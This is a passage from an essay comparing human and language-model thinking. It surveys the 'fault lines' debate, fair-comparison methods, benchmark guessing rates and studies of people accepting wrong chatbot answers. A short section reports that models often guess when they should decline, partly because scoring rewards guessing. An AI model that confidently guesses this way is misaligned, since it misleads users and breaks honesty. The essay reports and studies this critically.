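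A speaker who recites may still be able to think, but fluency doesn't prove it. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can think has to ask something the applicant couldn't have prepared for.

### Seven fault lines

Other writers deny that people and models are alike. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that language models differ from people at every one.

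| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from their senses and from other people | Start from text |
| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and have intuitions about objects and minds | Have statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
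| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Care about the outcome and live with it | Predict likely words |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for the danger that plausible wording takes the place of checking, so that readers feel they know something although nobody has judged whether it is true. They think the danger remains even when the answers are accurate.

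Some of these differences are hard to dispute. A language model has no childhood memories and can't lose a job over a wrong answer. Other claimed differences go beyond the evidence. A model that keeps count of the characters in a line, or plans to end a couplet with "rabbit", is doing more than associating words that tend to occur together.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token in the vocabulary is a dot, with arrows leading to the tokens that can follow it and a probability on each arrow. The program moves from dot to dot, and the sequence of tokens it visits is the text. On their account, no region of the graph corresponds to a concept or to the truth, so an apparent conclusion is only the place where the walk stopped.

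Taken literally, this would give "the" the same next-token probabilities wherever it appeared. But a model is likely to continue "The children ran to the" with "door" and "The sailor climbed the" with "mast". The paper allows for this by letting the probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so each dot is in effect a whole text rather than a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. No program could store a probability for every arrow, so a model has to compute them, and the graph doesn't show how. We could put a person's speech on the same graph, because each possible next word has some probability at any moment. So we can't use the graph to determine whether people and models differ.

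Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested Llama models on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. The true statements produced different patterns of internal activity from the false ones, and by shifting those patterns the researchers could make a model treat false statements as true. The patterns may reflect what people generally believe rather than truth itself, but they are still the kind of internal difference that the paper says doesn't exist.

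### A person with a library, a model without one

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about plausible wording but object to the comparison behind it. It compares a whole person, who has a body, a history, colleagues and something to lose, with a text generator without the instructions, search tools, users and companies that shape what a chatbot does in practice. They argue that much of the contrast comes from this choice of what to compare.

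Cabitza and Colombo also think the comparison describes human reasoning too favorably. People often mistake correlations for causes, feel surer than they should, and fail to suspend judgment when the evidence is poor. Human knowledge is often reliable because people use written records, repeated experiments and critical review to catch individual mistakes. A telescope can't perceive anything, but astronomers learn a great deal by using one. Cabitza and Colombo think we should judge a language model the same way, as part of the practice in which people use it.

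Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss search tools and external memory, but they say these make a model more convincing without giving it more knowledge. This seems too strict, because a doctor who looks up a dose also relies on an outside source, and we would trust the doctor less if they didn't. Still, the reply doesn't remove all seven differences, because a person with no library or colleagues can still see a bear coming and want to get away from it.

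### Comparing like with like

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a mistake in research on animals, and later applied it to neural networks. The mistake is to define an ability by the way people exercise it and to exaggerate how well they do. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, for example, the children sat near a parent and watched another human, while the chimpanzees watched a member of a different species through a barrier. The children's better results could be mistaken for evidence of a deeper understanding of other minds.

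Masley (2026) says in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that most people wrongly imagine the mind as a cinema with a small observer inside, so they assume that all thinking needs a conscious observer. Once, only people and animals lifted things, but nobody objects when we say that a forklift does. Masley thinks that using a human word for a machine is misleading if the machine lacks the abilities the word implies, but so is refusing to use it if the machine has them.

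In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. They rest on the distinction between competence, which is what someone or something is able to do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone's advice was roughly to:

- give machines the limits that people have
- give people the limits that machines have
- adapt the task so that each has a fair chance to show what it can do

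One of Firestone's examples of limiting people involves image-recognition programs, which sometimes labelled what looked like meaningless patterns as familiar objects. No person would volunteer these labels, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and asked which one the machine had picked, people chose the machine's label far more often than they would have by chance.

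Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in research on language. An earlier study had reported that people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did, but only the people had received training before the test. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, a large model did better than the people.

The paper on fault lines also makes an unfair comparison. It says a model reading a transcript might take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral statement, whereas people would notice the tense voice and facial expression. But a person with only the transcript wouldn't hear the voice or see the face either.

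For a fair comparison, researchers should also test people on the altered riddles that a model fails, as Fascendini and colleagues did. If a model succeeds where people fail, researchers should ask whether the answers were in its training data.

However, someone deciding whether to rely on a model may care more about performance than competence. Airline passengers with a tired pilot would take little comfort in knowing that the pilot flies very well when rested. Similarly, a chatbot that gives wrong answers to carelessly phrased questions is unreliable for the people who ask them, even if a better prompt would show that it has the ability to answer correctly.

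### Calling people parrots

Correcting a flattering picture of people can also insult them. Bender objects that the comparison dehumanizes people. She counts an inner life and a point of view as part of being fully human, and calling someone a stochastic parrot, in her sense of the phrase, denies that they have a point of view to express.

In her slides, Bender quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that people who describe machines in human terms also start to describe people in mechanical ones. His example was writing about computer-assisted teaching, which he thought reduced education to something like training a dog's reflexes. Bender's own example is a 2021 blog post by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which compared language models with deafblind people. According to Bender, the comparison likened disabled people to something that is plainly not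 human, and it could not show that models have inner lives and relationships.

The objection is strongest against Altman's version, because "so r u" makes a claim about what people are. The argument that people do it too needs only a claim about some of the things people say. Mill wrote that his fellow Christians repeated doctrines without feeling their meaning, but he didn't deny that they had minds, and he wanted them to think about what they repeated. A teacher who tells a student "you're just repeating the book" likewise assumes that the student can do better.

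Fluency is weak evidence of thought, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that a person who speaks mostly in stock phrases after a stroke can no longer think. Speech is only a small part of the evidence that a person thinks, and some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and play chess. People's rights also don't depend on how original their conversation is.

### Knowing when you don't know

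Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe one of the seven differences this way: "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." An LLM does have to produce some token, but its tokens can spell out "I don't know", so we can test whether models decline to answer when they should.

A firm that tests AI models does this with factual questions on a broad range of topics, and measures

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

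If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its guessing rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Guessing rate, fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
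| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model could get a low rate by refusing every question, but Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall score on this test when Artificial Analysis published its results in October. Knowing a lot doesn't guarantee a low rate. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-most questions right, after Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on more than half of those it couldn't answer correctly.

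Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that "I don't know" is just another likely string of words, with no sense of uncertainty behind it. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the rabbit couplet, found evidence against this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features that lead it to decline by default, and features for familiar names that suppress them. It answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". When the researchers turned up the features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin played chess. So the model has an internal signal related to what information it has, but a familiar name can trigger that signal even when the model has no other information about the person.

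Familiar words mislead people too. In 2015 Stav Atir and colleagues asked people how much they knew about personal finance terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". Many people claimed to know something about the invented terms, especially those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance. In another experiment, an easy quiz about famous American places made people more likely to claim to know towns that don't exist. In a Cincinnati survey around 1980, about a third of people gave an opinion on the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which was also invented. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

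Artificial Analysis's test has no human score, but one set of experiments allows a rough comparison. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Their results imply guessing rates between 44% and 76% for groups working without AI. This shows that people often answer when they should decline, but the questions were too different from the test's to show that people guess more than models do.

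Some of these participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Every group working for money without AI gave more wrong answers than right ones, so on average they would have earned more by declining every question.

In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models guess partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. People who take multiple-choice exams with those rules learn to answer every question for a similar reason.

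### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

In the film experiments, groups that could consult a chatbot declined to answer 1% to 8% of the questions, compared with 17% to 44% for groups that could not. Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen questions that their model nearly always got wrong. When no money was at stake, access to the model cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

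Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar test with seven reasoning problems like the one about the bat and the ball. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. On each problem, the researchers secretly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it a little over half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

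The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and hears the same from a chatbot hasn't given up much judgment. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with a chatbot got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both figures include problems on which they didn't consult it. People with a chatbot were also more confident overall, although about half of their answers were wrong.

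Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and describe AI as a "System 3" alongside fast and slow thinking. They add that deferring to a good system can be sensible. Chatbots usually get such problems right, and the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had rigged this one. But anyone who copied "10 cents" and couldn't have defended it was parroting in the ability sense, and chatbots may be making that kind of parroting more common.

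In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without the payment or feedback. Even so, they got only 45.5% of problems right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem they did without the chatbot.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that people who enjoy such thinking less were easier to persuade.

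Fluency is therefore a poor reason to accept an answer. A user can learn more by changing the question. Someone who asks how much notice a landlord must give could add that the tenant has stopped paying rent, then check an official source to see whether the law treats that case differently and whether the model's answer changed accordingly. This tests transfer, the ability to apply knowledge to a changed case, and a model that only recited an answer would fail.

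Careful reading isn't enough protection, since people who know that Noah built the Ark still miss the mistake about Moses. It is safer to use checks that don't depend on noticing an odd sentence, such as running the program, redoing the sum or opening every court case the text cites. Writing down an answer before looking at the chatbot's might help too, because any disagreement would then be in writing.
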